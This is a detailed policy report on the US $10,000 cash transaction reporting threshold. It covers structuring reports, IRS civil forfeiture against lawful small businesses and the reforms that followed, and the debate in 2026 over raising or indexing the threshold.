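Some people may also respond to a cash threshold in ways that bunching does not capture. In 2011 Italy banned cash payments above 1,000 euros. Russo's *Cash Thresholds, Cash Expenditure and Tax Evasion* reports that households with self-employed members then cut their cash spending more than other households did. Someone who stops using cash removes transactions from above the threshold but adds none just below it.

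### Why most alerts are innocent

Even strong bunching does not show who split their deposits. In the invented table, 800 of the 1,040 deposits just below the threshold would have been there anyway, and their size does not distinguish them from the other 240.

A system that examines each customer's pattern should do better, but it has to find a few structurers among many ordinary businesses. Suppose 50 of a bank's 10,000 business customers who deposit cash are structuring, and the bank's software flags 90 percent of the structurers and 4 percent of the rest. These rates are also invented.

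| | Structuring | Not structuring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 45 | 398 | 443 |
| Reported after review | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Only 45 of the 443 alerts, about 10 percent, concern a structurer. The software flags just 4 percent of innocent customers, but they outnumber structurers 199 to 1. The share of alerts that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of customers who structure, *s* is the share of structurers flagged and *f* is the share of innocent customers flagged. Halving *f* to 2 percent would raise the share of correct alerts only to about 18 percent. If 500 of the customers were structuring instead of 50, 54 percent of alerts would be correct with the same software.

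This is why the analyst's review matters so much. In the example, the review dismisses nine out of ten false alarms but also five real structurers, so half of the SARs are correct. That could be reasonable for a report that serves as a lead, but it would be a poor basis for action against the customer, such as seizing an account because of the pattern of deposits.

Software can easily spot a run of deposits below the $10,000 threshold, but honest businesses make those too. A store whose weekly deposit rises with inflation may spend a few years in the $9,000s before it crosses the threshold, and in that time its ordinary takings can look like an attempt to stay below it. Such cases complicate the claim in *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (Ruehsen and Murphy, 2024) that structuring is so easy to spot that compliance staff regard the reports as something of a nuisance.

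### Counting the reports

According to GAO, financial institutions reported more than 900,000 structuring activities on SARs in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. GAO also counted more than 500,000 structuring SARs in 2023 for transactions below the CTR threshold, which is a count of reports rather than activities.

One SAR can report several activities. Suppose a customer brings $12,000 to the bank, cancels the deposit when the teller mentions a CTR, and deposits $9,000 the next day. The bank can file one SAR that lists two structuring activities, one for the canceled deposit and one for the $9,000 deposit below the threshold.

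The larger figure also includes attempts to avoid other rules. For example, banks must keep records of funds transfers of $3,000 or more, and splitting a transfer to avoid the record also counts as structuring on the SAR form. GAO reports in a footnote that more than 575,000 SARs filed in fiscal year 2023 were for structuring to avoid the CTR threshold. That is probably the best figure for the effect of the $10,000 threshold, because it counts each report once and excludes structuring to avoid other rules.

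Ruehsen and Murphy expected money services businesses alone to file about 600,000 structuring-related SARs in 2023. They added up FinCEN's figures for several categories of structuring, so they may have counted some reports more than once. Some of those categories concern recordkeeping rules.

None of these figures measures how many people structured cash. Banks can report the same customer again every few months, and they report some customers who did nothing wrong and miss some who did structure cash.

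### Whether evasion is a useful signal

Most of the law enforcement agencies GAO interviewed emphasized that criminals know about CTRs and change their behavior to avoid them. Many officials said this makes criminals easier to catch, because splitting cash can lead a bank to file a SAR. On this view, the CTR requirement can be valuable even when no one files a CTR. A stronger version of the argument is that the threshold is valuable mainly because it provokes these attempts to avoid it.

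If banks did not report large deposits, a drug dealer with $90,000 in cash could deposit it all at once. To avoid a currency transaction report, he needs at least nine transactions, and perhaps several helpers and accounts, and each one gives someone another chance to notice. Splitting the deposits may also help prove that he was trying to hide the money.

Investigators seem to use the resulting reports. From fiscal year 2019 to 2022, they accessed structuring SARs through FinCEN's portal more than 450,000 times a year. Even if each of the 900,000 or so structuring activities had its own SAR, that would be about one access for every two reports filed. Over ten years, users of the same portal accessed about one CTR in 18. The comparison is rough, because opening the same SAR twice counts as two accesses, but the gap is large. Few cases seem to start from CTRs. IRS Criminal Investigation, one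 of their heaviest users, attributed about 35 new cases a year to them between 2020 and 2022.

The signal is weaker for criminals who own or control a cash business. They can mix illegal cash with the takings of a restaurant or a concert venue and deposit it all openly. The bank may file CTRs, but they will look like those of similar businesses, and if the bank has exempted the business, it won't file any. The threshold therefore mostly exposes criminals who lack a plausible business to explain their deposits.

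Ruehsen and Murphy argue that the pandemic revealed how common this mixing had been. They expected that when restaurants and similar businesses closed in spring 2020, criminals would have to split their cash instead. Structuring reports from banks began to rise in April 2020. Statistical tests dated a lasting rise in the average to June for money services businesses and to August for banks.

Other explanations also fit the timing. Ruehsen and Murphy acknowledge that institutions may have looked harder for structuring. Honest businesses also changed their habits that spring. A restaurant whose weekly deposit fell from $14,000 to $9,000 would have started to appear just below the threshold. If business closures were the main cause, reports should have fallen once the businesses reopened. Reports from money services businesses peaked in 2021 and then returned to their 2020 level, but those from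 banks stayed high.

Evasion is also weaker evidence of other crimes than the officials' argument implies. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers cancel or split a large transaction because they are uncomfortable giving personal information. The bank has to report these customers even if their money is legal. If the threshold leads someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed, catching them should not count as a benefit of the threshold.

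The officials are probably right that the threshold helps them catch some criminals who would otherwise deposit their cash unnoticed, but nobody has shown that this is its main value. FinCEN could test this by tracing how many of a random sample of structuring SARs led to a conviction for something other than structuring. The survey of agencies that use CTRs doesn't answer the question. Most agencies said they could have used structuring SARs instead. But most of those SARs exist only because people are trying to avoid a CTR, so abolishing the CTR would soon eliminate many of them too.

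## Seizing money for structuring, and the innocent businesses caught

The federal government can seize the money involved in structuring as well as prosecute the customer. It usually takes the money through civil forfeiture, a court action against the property itself that requires no criminal conviction of the owner. The law allows this even if the owner earned the money lawfully. In the early 2010s, IRS criminal investigators used this power heavily against small businesses, often with little evidence beyond the pattern of their deposits. They largely stopped after October 2014, when the New York Times reported on the practice.

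### From the warrant to the settlement

Suppose the owner of the tile shop keeps making cash deposits of between $9,000 and $10,000 for several months, for a total of $240,000. The bank files SARs, and a task force of IRS agents, prosecutors and local police decides to investigate. In *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit of the IRS, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration describes what usually happened next in such cases.

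An agent swore an affidavit listing the deposits and took it to a judge. If the judge found probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that the owner had structured the deposits, the judge signed a seizure warrant. The agents served it on the bank and took the money in the account. Most owners had no chance to explain first. Of the 229 interviews with owners that the auditors read, 210 took place after the seizure. In 60 interviews, the agents never mentioned that they had taken the money.

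The affidavits relied mainly on the deposits. The auditors obtained warrant applications or similar papers for 235 investigations, and 89 percent listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. In 40 percent, a bank employee also described behavior that suggested the customer knew about CTRs, such as taking back some of the cash. But in 29 percent, some of the customer's transactions were above $10,000, which is odd for someone trying to avoid reports.

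After the seizure, the IRS sent the owner a notice. If she did nothing, she lost all $60,000. She could file a petition conceding the structuring and asking for leniency. The IRS formula for petitions started with a penalty of 10 percent of the amount structured, here $24,000, so she might get $36,000 back. Or she could contest the seizure by filing a claim, and prosecutors then had 90 days to sue for the money. In court the government had to show that structuring was more likely than not (a preponderance of the evidence), while a criminal conviction would have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

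The auditors reviewed 301 investigations and found only one owner whose case reached a judgment. She won because the government had filed its suit too late. In at least 37 cases, the settlement papers included a promise not to prosecute. The auditors could not tell whether prosecutors had used the threat of charges solely to get the money, but an owner who has just been told she committed a felony may well give up a good defense in exchange for such a promise.

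### Five owners

The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture, represented the owners in the best-known cases. Most of the published details come from the owners' side.

Carole Hinders ran a Mexican restaurant in Arnolds Park, Iowa, that accepted only cash and checks. Two IRS agents came to her home and told her they had seized $32,820.56 from her checking account. Finney (2014), in *Forfeiture Target Calls it 'a Violation of Civil Rights'*, dates the visit to May 2013, while her lawyers date the seizure to August. In December 2014, a week after she testified under oath, the government moved to drop the case and return the money. But it asked the court to let it sue again later, according to the Institute for Justice's *Iowa Forfeiture Victim Will Get Her Money Back* (2014).

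That request affected who paid her legal costs. A 2000 federal law requires the government to pay the legal fees of an owner who "substantially prevails" in a civil forfeiture case. The court dismissed the Hinders case but left the government free to refile it. An appeals court then held that she had not substantially prevailed and so could not recover her fees, according to Justia's *United States v. Hinders* (2016).

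The IRS seized $107,702.66 from Lyndon McLellan, a business owner in North Carolina, emptying his bank account. When he said that his checks to vendors would bounce, the agents replied that they could do nothing, according to the Institute for Justice. The government tried to end his case in much the same way as the previous one, but in February 2016 a court ruled that this would unfairly deprive him of the chance to seek fees, costs and interest (Institute for Justice (2016)).

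Suppose the owner of the tile shop has a 70 percent chance of winning back her $60,000 in court, a lawyer would cost $20,000, and prosecutors offer to return half the money. If she has to pay the lawyer even when she wins, fighting is worth $22,000 on average (70 percent of $60,000, minus $20,000), so she should accept the $30,000. If the government pays her lawyer whenever she wins, fighting is worth $36,000 (70 percent of $60,000, minus 30 percent of $20,000), so she should refuse. A government that can drop weak cases without paying the owner's legal fees can therefore get settlements even from owners who would probably win.

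Owners could also wait years for a chance to argue their case. In May 2012 the IRS took more than $446,000 from the Hirsch brothers, who distributed candy and cigarettes to convenience stores on Long Island. The government never sued for the money, so the brothers had no court case in which to contest the seizure. The IRS didn't agree to return the money until January 2015, according to the Institute for Justice report *Seize First, Question Later* (Carpenter and Salzman, 2015).

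Not all of these owners were clearly innocent of structuring as the law defines it. Terry Dehko, who ran a supermarket in Michigan, seems to have been innocent. His insurance covered only $10,000 in cash, so he had a reason unrelated to CTRs for making small deposits. The IRS seized $35,651 and offered to return 20 percent, but he refused and got all of it back after almost a year.

Randy and Karen Sowers, who ran a dairy farm in Maryland, had a weaker case. A bank teller told them that deposits above $10,000 required a special form, so they began making smaller deposits to avoid the paperwork. They had earned the money at farmers' markets, but splitting deposits to avoid the form is still illegal. The IRS seized $62,936, and the couple settled for the return of about half. The Hirsch brothers may have had a similar problem. Several banks had closed their accounts because cash businesses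 were a nuisance, and the brothers said they made smaller deposits to spare the next bank the trouble.

The Sowers case shows the injustice more clearly than the Dehko case. A better investigation would have cleared Dehko, but it might only have confirmed that the Sowers couple had broken the law. The couple still lost $29,500, even though they had kept their deposits under $10,000 to save a bank some paperwork.

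### How often the money was lawful

The IRS made 2,501 seizures for suspected structuring from 2005 to 2012, taking more than $242 million in total, according to data Carpenter and Salzman obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The annual number of seizures rose from 114 to 639. Of all the seizures, 86 percent were civil, and half were for less than about $34,000.

These figures probably count each bank account or other asset separately. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found 241 investigations with civil seizures for structuring in fiscal year 2012, involving 513 assets. So fewer owners were affected than the 2,501 seizures suggest, and the typical owner may have lost more than $34,000.

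The IRS seized $116 million that it did not keep. Carpenter and Salzman took this as a sign that the agency was seizing more than it could justify. They may be right, but the data don't show why the IRS kept less than it took. If a guilty owner settled and got half the money back, that half is counted in the $116 million.

The inspector general's auditors read case files, which makes their study stronger evidence about the owners. They took a random sample of 306 from 431 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS made civil seizures mainly for structuring. They dropped five that did not fit and looked for the source of the money in the other 301.

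| What the auditors found | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Lawful money, no other violation | 231 |
| Lawful money, with tax violations | 21 |
| Illegal money or another illegal activity | 26 |
| Could not tell | 23 |
| Total | 301 |

The money was lawful in 91 percent of the investigations where the auditors could determine its source (252 of 278). Counting all 23 unclear cases as illegal would lower the share only to 84 percent. In the 231 cases with no other violation, the government kept $17.1 million.

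Carpenter and Salzman had classified only just over a third of seizures as civil cases in which the IRS suspected nothing but structuring. Their figure covers earlier years and is based on which part of the law agents cited, not on what they eventually found. The two results are compatible if agents often suspected another crime and then found no evidence of one.

But an owner whose money was lawful could still be guilty of structuring. In 141 of the 229 interviews, or 62 percent, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted to deliberately staying below $10,000. These statements do not quite amount to a confession, because a store owner with Dehko's insurance policy could truthfully make both without having meant to avoid the form. Some of the other 88 owners may have lied, so the share who were guilty could be higher or lower than 62 percent.

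Agents did little to separate guilty owners from innocent ones. In 54 cases, the owner gave an explanation, such as an insurance limit or the need for cash to buy stock, but the auditors found evidence in only 11 of these cases that agents had considered it. The auditors also called the owner's explanation reasonable in another 30 cases, but some of these, such as the hassle of filling out forms, would not be a defense in court.

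The audit may understate tax violations. In 39 interviews, the owner admitted wanting to hide transactions from the government, and some wanted to avoid an audit. Agents had looked for tax crimes in most of the 231 cases without a violation other than structuring. But the auditors found evidence of an ordinary tax examination in only five of the 301 cases, so underpayment that fell short of a crime could easily have gone unnoticed.

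Penalties bore little relation to what owners had done. The IRS seized about $262,000 from a car dealer and returned none of it, although he denied structuring and said he normally made deposits under $10,000. In a case from the same field office, a gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid an IRS audit, according to the evidence. The IRS seized $500,000 and returned $450,000.

State and local police also had a financial interest in forfeiture, because those who worked on a case could receive up to 80 percent of the proceeds. They received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from civil structuring seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015. Neither study can show how far this influenced the choice of cases. But some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" seizures, in which agents seized the money early and settled, and police who received a share had little reason to object.

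### The government's defense

Richard Weber, who led the IRS investigators, replied that his division "never violated the structuring laws" and that these laws do not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. John Cronan of the Justice Department said in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Hearing on Internal Revenue Service and U.S. Department of Justice Efforts* (2018) that structuring deprives investigators of information whatever the source of the money, and that a judge has to approve each seizure warrant on the same standard as an arrest warrant.

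Weber and Cronan were right about the law, and the 141 admissions suggest that many of the owners had broken it. But the judge's approval protected owners less than Cronan implied, because the judge heard only from the government, and agents had rarely asked the owner for an explanation. Probable cause may be enough to freeze an account for a few weeks while someone checks, but it is a poor basis for holding a company's working capital for a year. Civil forfeitures that went to court took an average of 460 days.

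Although structuring is a crime, it does not justify taking most of the money from an owner who has paid the tax and hidden no other crime. The IRS accepted in its own 10 percent formula that a partial penalty could be enough, but it applied the formula only to owners who filed petitions, and most cases in the audit ended another way.

### What the reforms changed

On October 17, 2014, the IRS announced that it would no longer seek forfeiture for structuring alone when the money came from a lawful source, unless a senior official approved it because of "exceptional circumstances". The IRS did not define that term. *Due Process for Cash Civil Forfeitures in Structuring Cases*, a law review article, points out that the policy did not change the law. A lawyer named Johnson explained in Reason's *Civil Asset Forfeiture* that if the agency ignored the policy, neither the owner nor a judge could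 do anything. The auditors reviewed 28 investigations with seizures in fiscal year 2015 and considered the government's actions in five of them inconsistent with the policy. In three others, they found no evidence that the IRS had followed it.

The Justice Department adopted its own policy in March 2015. Prosecutors could generally seize structured money only after filing criminal charges, or if a supervisor agreed there was probable cause to link the money to another crime. A senior official could approve other seizures if they served a "compelling law enforcement interest". Prosecutors also had to file a civil or criminal case within 150 days or return the money. The policy would have helped the Hirsch brothers, but it applied only to future cases. Prosecutors could still charge an owner with structuring lawful money and then seize it.

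Congress enacted the main limit on the IRS in July 2019, in section 1201 of the Taxpayer First Act. The IRS may seize property for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner structured the money to conceal another crime (Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*). An earlier bill, the Clyde-Hirsch-Sowers RESPECT Act, was named after some of the owners (the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 114-730*).

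The IRS must also try to find and notify the owners within 30 days, though a court can allow 30 more if there is an imminent threat to national security or someone's safety (CustomsMobile). If an owner requests a hearing within 30 days of the notice, the IRS must return the property unless a court finds probable cause to believe that the money was structured and that it either came from an illegal source or was structured to hide another crime. The court normally has 30 days to hold the hearing, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 31, §5317*.

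The tile shop's owner could therefore expect a hearing within about three months. The IRS had argued for seizing first because an owner who knew about the investigation might move the money. This process also addresses that concern, because the money stays frozen until the hearing. The owner can still explain her deposits before the government can keep it.

The 2019 law restricts only seizures "by the Internal Revenue Service", according to the statute's text on Justia, so it does not bind other federal agencies. It does not affect forfeiture as part of a criminal sentence, and structuring lawful money remains a felony. The auditors had found nine cases in which prosecutors charged the owners of legal businesses without evidence of any other crime, and the law still allows such prosecutions. An owner who splits deposits to hide unreported income can also still lose the money, because tax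 evasion is another crime.

### Refunds and recent data

The 2019 law did not refund owners whose money had been seized before it passed, but the IRS had begun doing so in 2016, after a second congressional hearing. The IRS sent more than 1,800 letters inviting people with a possible claim in 691 cases to petition for a refund, and it received 464 petitions (Fort, 2018, *Written Testimony of John D, Fort, Chief, Criminal Investigation, Internal Revenue Service*). It could decide only cases that had never gone to court, and it referred the rest to the Justice Department.

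| | IRS decided | Justice Department decided |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions | 208 | 256 |
| IRS favored a refund | 174 | 194 |
| Granted | 174 | 41 |
| Money returned | $9.9 million | $1.9 million |

The Justice Department kept $22.2 million. Cronan told the House Ways and Means Committee that the unsuccessful petitioners included people who had committed other crimes or continued structuring after the seizure. Fort said that the IRS, in line with its 2014 policy, had given particular weight to whether the violation was minor or part of a larger criminal scheme. The Justice Department had not applied its own new policy to old cases.

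Cronan's reasons would justify some of the refusals, but he did not say how many petitions fell into each category, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 215 unsuccessful petitioners were ordinary business owners like the Sowers couple. In at least 227 of the 691 cases, no one filed a petition. Some owners may have thought they had no chance, and others may have been afraid to deal with the government again.

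The number of structuring investigations with civil seizures fell from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and then to 22 in 2015, the first year under the new IRS policy. The Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes* found from the agency's forfeiture database that structuring accounted for more than 25 percent of IRS seizures in 2012 but only half a percent in 2019. Most of the decline came before Congress acted in 2019, so the law mainly keeps the IRS from returning to its old practice.

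There seem to be no published figures after 2019. The IRS does not publish the database, and the institute obtained its copy only after a seven-year dispute that ended in a federal appeals court. Banks still report structuring hundreds of thousands of times a year, so the IRS could find many cases if it wanted to.

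## Deciding whether to raise the $10,000 threshold

Many of the business owners whose money the IRS seized had been avoiding reports on sums that would have been far below the 1972 threshold after adjusting for inflation. In the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, Congress told the Treasury to consider whether to raise the threshold and whether to tie it to inflation. Inflation is a reason to raise it, but investigators use reports on small transactions almost as often as reports on large ones, which makes the decision harder.

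### How far the threshold has fallen

Consumer prices rose about 7.3-fold between 1972 and 2023, an average of only about 4 percent a year. GAO therefore puts the 2023 equivalent of the original threshold at about $72,880. In 2023, $10,000 bought what about $1,370 had bought in 1972, well below even the $5,000 threshold that the Treasury first proposed. If prices rose by 3 percent a year after 2023, the 2026 equivalent would be about $79,600.

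### How many reports a higher threshold would remove

GAO counted how many of the CTRs that institutions filed would still have been required with a higher threshold. A $20,000 threshold would have reduced filings in fiscal year 2023 by 65 percent. GAO also calculated an inflation-adjusted threshold for each year, which rose from $57,348 in fiscal year 2014 to $73,445 in 2023. That threshold would have reduced filings by at least 90 percent in each of those years.

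Doubling the threshold removes so many reports because most reportable transactions are only a little above $10,000. Sums of money often follow a power law, in which the number of transactions above an amount falls by the same proportion each time the amount doubles. If cash transactions follow one, raising the threshold to *T* would leave (10,000/*T*)^*a* of today's reports, where a larger *a* means that large transactions are rarer.

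The result for $20,000 gives the exponent *a*. If 35 percent of reports remain when the threshold doubles, *a* is log(1/0.35)/log 2, or about 1.5. A threshold of $72,880 would be 7.288 times as high as $10,000, and 7.288 to the power of 1.5 is about 20. About one report in 20 would therefore remain, a cut of about 95 percent.

GAO also published the number of reports in several dollar ranges for fiscal years 2014 to 2023, which lets us check the formula. The table's last column covers reports that law enforcement opened or downloaded through FinCEN's portal.

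| New threshold | All reports removed (formula) | All reports removed (data) | Accessed reports removed (data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 65% | 64% | 59% |
| $30,000 | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| $50,000 | 91% | 89% | 84% |
| $72,880 | 95% | 93% | 89% |

The formula works well near $10,000 but underestimates the number of very large transactions. It predicts 8.5 million reports above $72,880 over the ten years, but there were 12 million. In both columns, more than nine in ten reports exist only because the Treasury never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation, assuming people would have handled the same cash under an indexed threshold.

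These estimates assume customers would not change their behavior. Some people with slightly more than $20,000 would trim or split their deposits to stay under the new threshold, as some now do at $10,000, so the actual cut would probably be a little larger.

### Why inflation does not explain the growth in filings

Filings rose by 62 percent between fiscal years 2002 and 2023, while prices rose by roughly 70 percent. The power law implies that inflation alone should have raised filings by much more than 62 percent, so the similarity of the two figures does not show that inflation caused the whole increase.

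If the number of cash transactions had stayed the same and each had grown in line with prices, filings would have grown by a factor of about 1.7^1.5, or 2.2, because the fixed threshold would have fallen relative to the typical transaction. Institutions would have filed about 28 million reports in 2023 instead of the actual 20.9 million. This estimate is rough because it applies the formula to transactions that were below $10,000 in 2002, and CTRs contain no data on those.

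The same is true over a shorter period. GAO's inflation-adjusted threshold rose by 28 percent between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, which implies a 45 percent rise in filings. The actual rise was 36 percent, from 15.4 million to 20.9 million.

Something must therefore have held filings down, most likely the shift from cash to cards. GAO suggests that a further shift during the pandemic may have reduced filings in fiscal year 2020. The wider exemptions may also have reduced filings. Three bank and credit union representatives said that better software increased filings, especially of reports that combine several transactions.

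Since some of these changes raised filings and others lowered them, the 62 percent figure can't show how much inflation contributed. The changes also complicate the case for restoring the threshold to its 1972 purchasing power. The original aim was to report abnormally large cash transactions, and what counts as abnormal depends on how people pay as well as on prices. A $40,000 cash deposit may be more unusual today than a deposit of the same purchasing power was in 1972, because fewer businesses take most of their money in cash.

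### The case for raising it

Financial institutions want a higher threshold mainly because it would save work. A $20,000 threshold would have spared them about 13.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023. FinCEN's 2024 estimate of the burden works out to about $3.70 per report, according to GAO, so the saving would be about $50 million a year. At $10 per report, the lowest figure given by bankers who disputed FinCEN's estimates, the saving would be about $136 million.

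The higher figure is plausible for institutions that check reports by hand. One bank representative told GAO that a branch manager's review alone could take about 45 minutes. Casino representatives said reviewing and adding up one day's reports usually took 7 to 12 hours, and up to two days at peak times. But three large banks file nearly 30 percent of all CTRs, so raising the threshold would remove many reports that cost little to file.

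A higher threshold would also give fewer people a reason to structure. Suppose a dairy farmer takes in $12,000 of cash a week at farmers' markets. With a $20,000 threshold, she could deposit it all at once without a report. Other customers would be tempted to stay below $20,000, but there would be fewer of them, because by the formula, transactions between $20,000 and $22,000 are only about a third as common as those between $10,000 and $11,000. GAO thought a higher threshold might also reduce the number of SARs on structuring.

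This seems a stronger argument for raising the threshold than the cost of the forms. Someone who splits up lawful money to avoid a report can still go to prison, and the bank has to report the customer to the government as a suspect. A higher threshold would protect such people without requiring prosecutors to judge which of them are harmless.

Privacy groups argue that the government should not collect personal information about lawful transactions at all. Most of the four think tanks and privacy groups that GAO interviewed supported a higher threshold. One representative said that the reports disadvantage people who rely on cash, including low-income people and undocumented immigrants. GAO also cites a 2021 government survey in which privacy was the third most common reason people gave for not having a bank account. That survey asked about privacy in general, so it doesn't show that CTRs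 keep many people away from banks.

### What investigators expect to lose

GAO estimated from its survey that 76 percent of law enforcement agencies with direct access to CTRs expected a higher threshold to harm their work. About 75 percent wanted to keep the threshold at $10,000, and 52 percent thought a lower one would help them. State and local agencies were more likely to favor a lower threshold than federal agencies (65 percent compared with 38 percent).

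The last column of the table supports their objection. A $20,000 threshold would have removed 64 percent of all reports and 59 percent of those that investigators accessed. Deleting the same number of reports at random would have removed about 64 percent of the accessed ones, so choosing by amount is only slightly better than choosing at random.

That small advantage disappears above $20,000. Raising the threshold from $30,000 to $72,880 would remove another 14 percent of all reports but 15 percent of those that investigators open, because they open reports on large transactions somewhat more often. Exempting food retailers, restaurants and gas stations would be more selective, because investigators open reports on these businesses less often than average.

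Most agencies also see little connection between a transaction's size and the report's usefulness. When GAO asked agencies to compare reports above $50,000 with smaller ones, an estimated 72 percent saw no difference and another 16 percent found the smaller ones more useful. Officials from the office that supports US Attorneys disagreed, saying that federal prosecutors focus mainly on large amounts.

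An opened report may not have mattered to a case, so these figures can't show how many investigations a higher threshold would damage. FinCEN could learn more by sampling opened reports of transactions between $10,000 and $20,000 and asking the investigators what they would have done without those reports. According to GAO, FinCEN has not used its access data to evaluate the reporting requirements.

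IRS Criminal Investigation objected most forcefully, telling GAO that a higher threshold would leave it with fewer leads to review and seriously harm its ability to do its job. Citing its own analysis of how it uses CTRs, it disagreed with GAO's suggestion that the Treasury could raise the threshold without reducing their value to law enforcement. GAO kept its recommendation to reduce the number of unused reports but noted that raising the threshold was only one way to do so.

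The agency has particular reason to worry about losing casino reports, because it started 49 investigations from a project on casino CTRs. A uniform increase in the threshold would eliminate a larger share of reports from casinos than from any other type of filer, since so many casino transactions are close to $10,000. Investigators also use casino reports more than bank reports. In 2023, they accessed 4.3 percent of the casino reports filed since 2019, compared with 2.7 percent of those from banks and credit unions. The Treasury could avoid this loss by raising the threshold for banks and leaving it at $10,000 for casinos and for money services businesses, whose reports investigators use even more often than those from casinos.

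Homeland Security Investigations officials told GAO that a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it. Prosecutors need to show that the customer knew banks report large cash transactions, and the threshold has been $10,000 for more than fifty years. The problem would probably fade as people learned the new amount, but it could persist if the amount changed every year. Investigators could still use other evidence of knowledge, such as a teller having explained the reporting requirement to the customer.

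A higher threshold would also make evasion easier. The drug dealer with $90,000 in cash, who now needs at least nine transactions to avoid a report, would need five with a $20,000 threshold, three at $30,000 and two at $72,880. Tellers would have fewer chances to become suspicious of him.

### Comparing the options

The STREAMLINE Act, a bill in Congress, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and then adjust it periodically for inflation. A $30,000 threshold would have eliminated 79 percent of the reports in GAO's data. It would still be lower in real terms than the $10,000 threshold was in 1972, since $30,000 in 2023 was worth about $4,100 in 1972 dollars. Six of the 13 banks and credit unions GAO interviewed suggested minimum thresholds between $15,000 and $30,000, and two suggested $100,000 or more.

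Periodic indexing would limit future erosion of the threshold's real value without requiring banks to learn a new number every year. If the Treasury adjusted a $30,000 threshold every five years and prices rose by 3 percent a year, the first adjustment would raise it to about $34,800. Just before that adjustment, banks would be filing roughly a fifth to a quarter more reports than under continuous adjustment, and filings would then fall back. This drift is small compared with the drift since 1972. Annual indexing, which the merger notification rules use, would prevent nearly all of it.

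Agencies object less to indexing the threshold to future inflation than to raising it immediately. An estimated 51 percent told GAO that periodic adjustments for future inflation would harm their work, while 36 percent expected no effect. 72 percent expected harm if the threshold were raised to account for past inflation, which the survey said would bring it to about $74,000. The Treasury could therefore begin indexing from $10,000 while it decided whether to raise the threshold further. This would not reduce the number of reports much at first, but it would stop the threshold from falling in real terms during another long review.

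Fully adjusting the threshold for inflation, to about $73,000, would cut the most paperwork of any change to the dollar amount alone. Supporters can argue that this would only restore the threshold's original value. However, no known record explains why the Treasury chose $10,000 in 1972, so that choice is weak evidence of the right threshold today, particularly as people now use cash differently. Full adjustment would also remove 89 percent of the reports investigators accessed, including many that a $30,000 threshold would preserve.

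A bank can better judge whether a deposit is normal for a customer it has known for years, so the reporting threshold could be higher for established customers. This would work much like the existing exemptions but could be much simpler to apply, because the bank would not have to examine a business's revenue.

Giving long-standing customers a higher threshold has drawbacks. A long-established restaurant can still hide drug money, and criminals could buy an old business to get its higher threshold. The Treasury would have to decide whether a customer's history still counts after the business is sold or its bank merges with another. Nobody yet knows how many reports such a rule would remove, because GAO simulated changes in the dollar amount, not rules based on the length of the relationship.

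The most drastic option is to abolish CTRs and rely on SARs. Seven of the 13 banks and credit unions told GAO that this would reduce their burden the most. The other six preferred to send FinCEN data on all cash transactions automatically, with no report to prepare. That would leave no threshold to evade or adjust, but the government would receive a record of every cash deposit and withdrawal. Even among law enforcement agencies, an estimated 55 percent expected automatic reporting to harm their work, while 28 percent expected it to help.

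GAO also asked about abolishing CTRs but adding their main fields to SARs on structuring, and 54 percent of agencies expected harm. The extra fields would probably not help for long, since most of those SARs are filed only because the CTR requirement exists.

Of these options, moderately raising the threshold for banks and indexing it regularly seems the best supported. Doubling the threshold to $20,000 would remove nearly two-thirds of the reports and probably provide much of the benefit to innocent customers. Above $30,000, there are fewer reports left to remove, and investigators use them more. The choice between $20,000 and $30,000 depends on how much reports of smaller transactions contribute to cases, which FinCEN could study before deciding.

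### The Treasury's position in late 2026

Officials have considered raising the threshold before. In 2004 an advisory group of agencies and financial institutions looked at a $20,000 threshold, and in 2019 FinCEN asked users of the reports for their views. According to GAO, neither effort led to a change.

Congress had wanted the report by January 2022, but it was still unfinished in July 2026, when members of both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Gacki, to raise the threshold. She replied that the thresholds for CTRs and SARs "are being discussed at the highest levels of Treasury leadership" (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*).

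In September the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the report was five years overdue, though the delay was slightly under five years. Hill (2026), in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*, described the administration as moving toward looser requirements as part of a broader overhaul of anti-money-laundering rules.

Bessent's two answers that day left the form of the change unclear. According to PYMNTS, he first described a combination of "potentially raising the thresholds" and giving banks credit for how long they had known their clients. This could mean a higher threshold for everyone, with some further relief for established customers. Later he spoke of "threshold increases based on customer tenure" to help community banks, which could mean that the threshold for new customers would stay at $10,000. The first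 version would remove far more reports because it would also raise the threshold for new customers.

On October 5, FinCEN withdrew a 2020 proposal to extend the $10,000 threshold to cryptocurrency. It would have required banks and money services businesses to report transactions above $10,000 with "unhosted" wallets, which people control themselves without a company in between. The requirement would also have covered transactions totaling more than $10,000 within 24 hours, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026).

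On November 6 FinCEN also abandoned a plan to lower a threshold. Financial institutions must keep records of funds transfers of $3,000 or more and, under the Travel Rule, pass identifying information along with the money. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed cutting the recordkeeping threshold to $250 for some cross-border transfers, and FinCEN separately proposed the same cut to the Travel Rule threshold. Both thresholds stay at $3,000, and the withdrawal took effect on November 9, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Keely reported in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* (2026) that the plan would also have applied the requirements to cryptocurrency.

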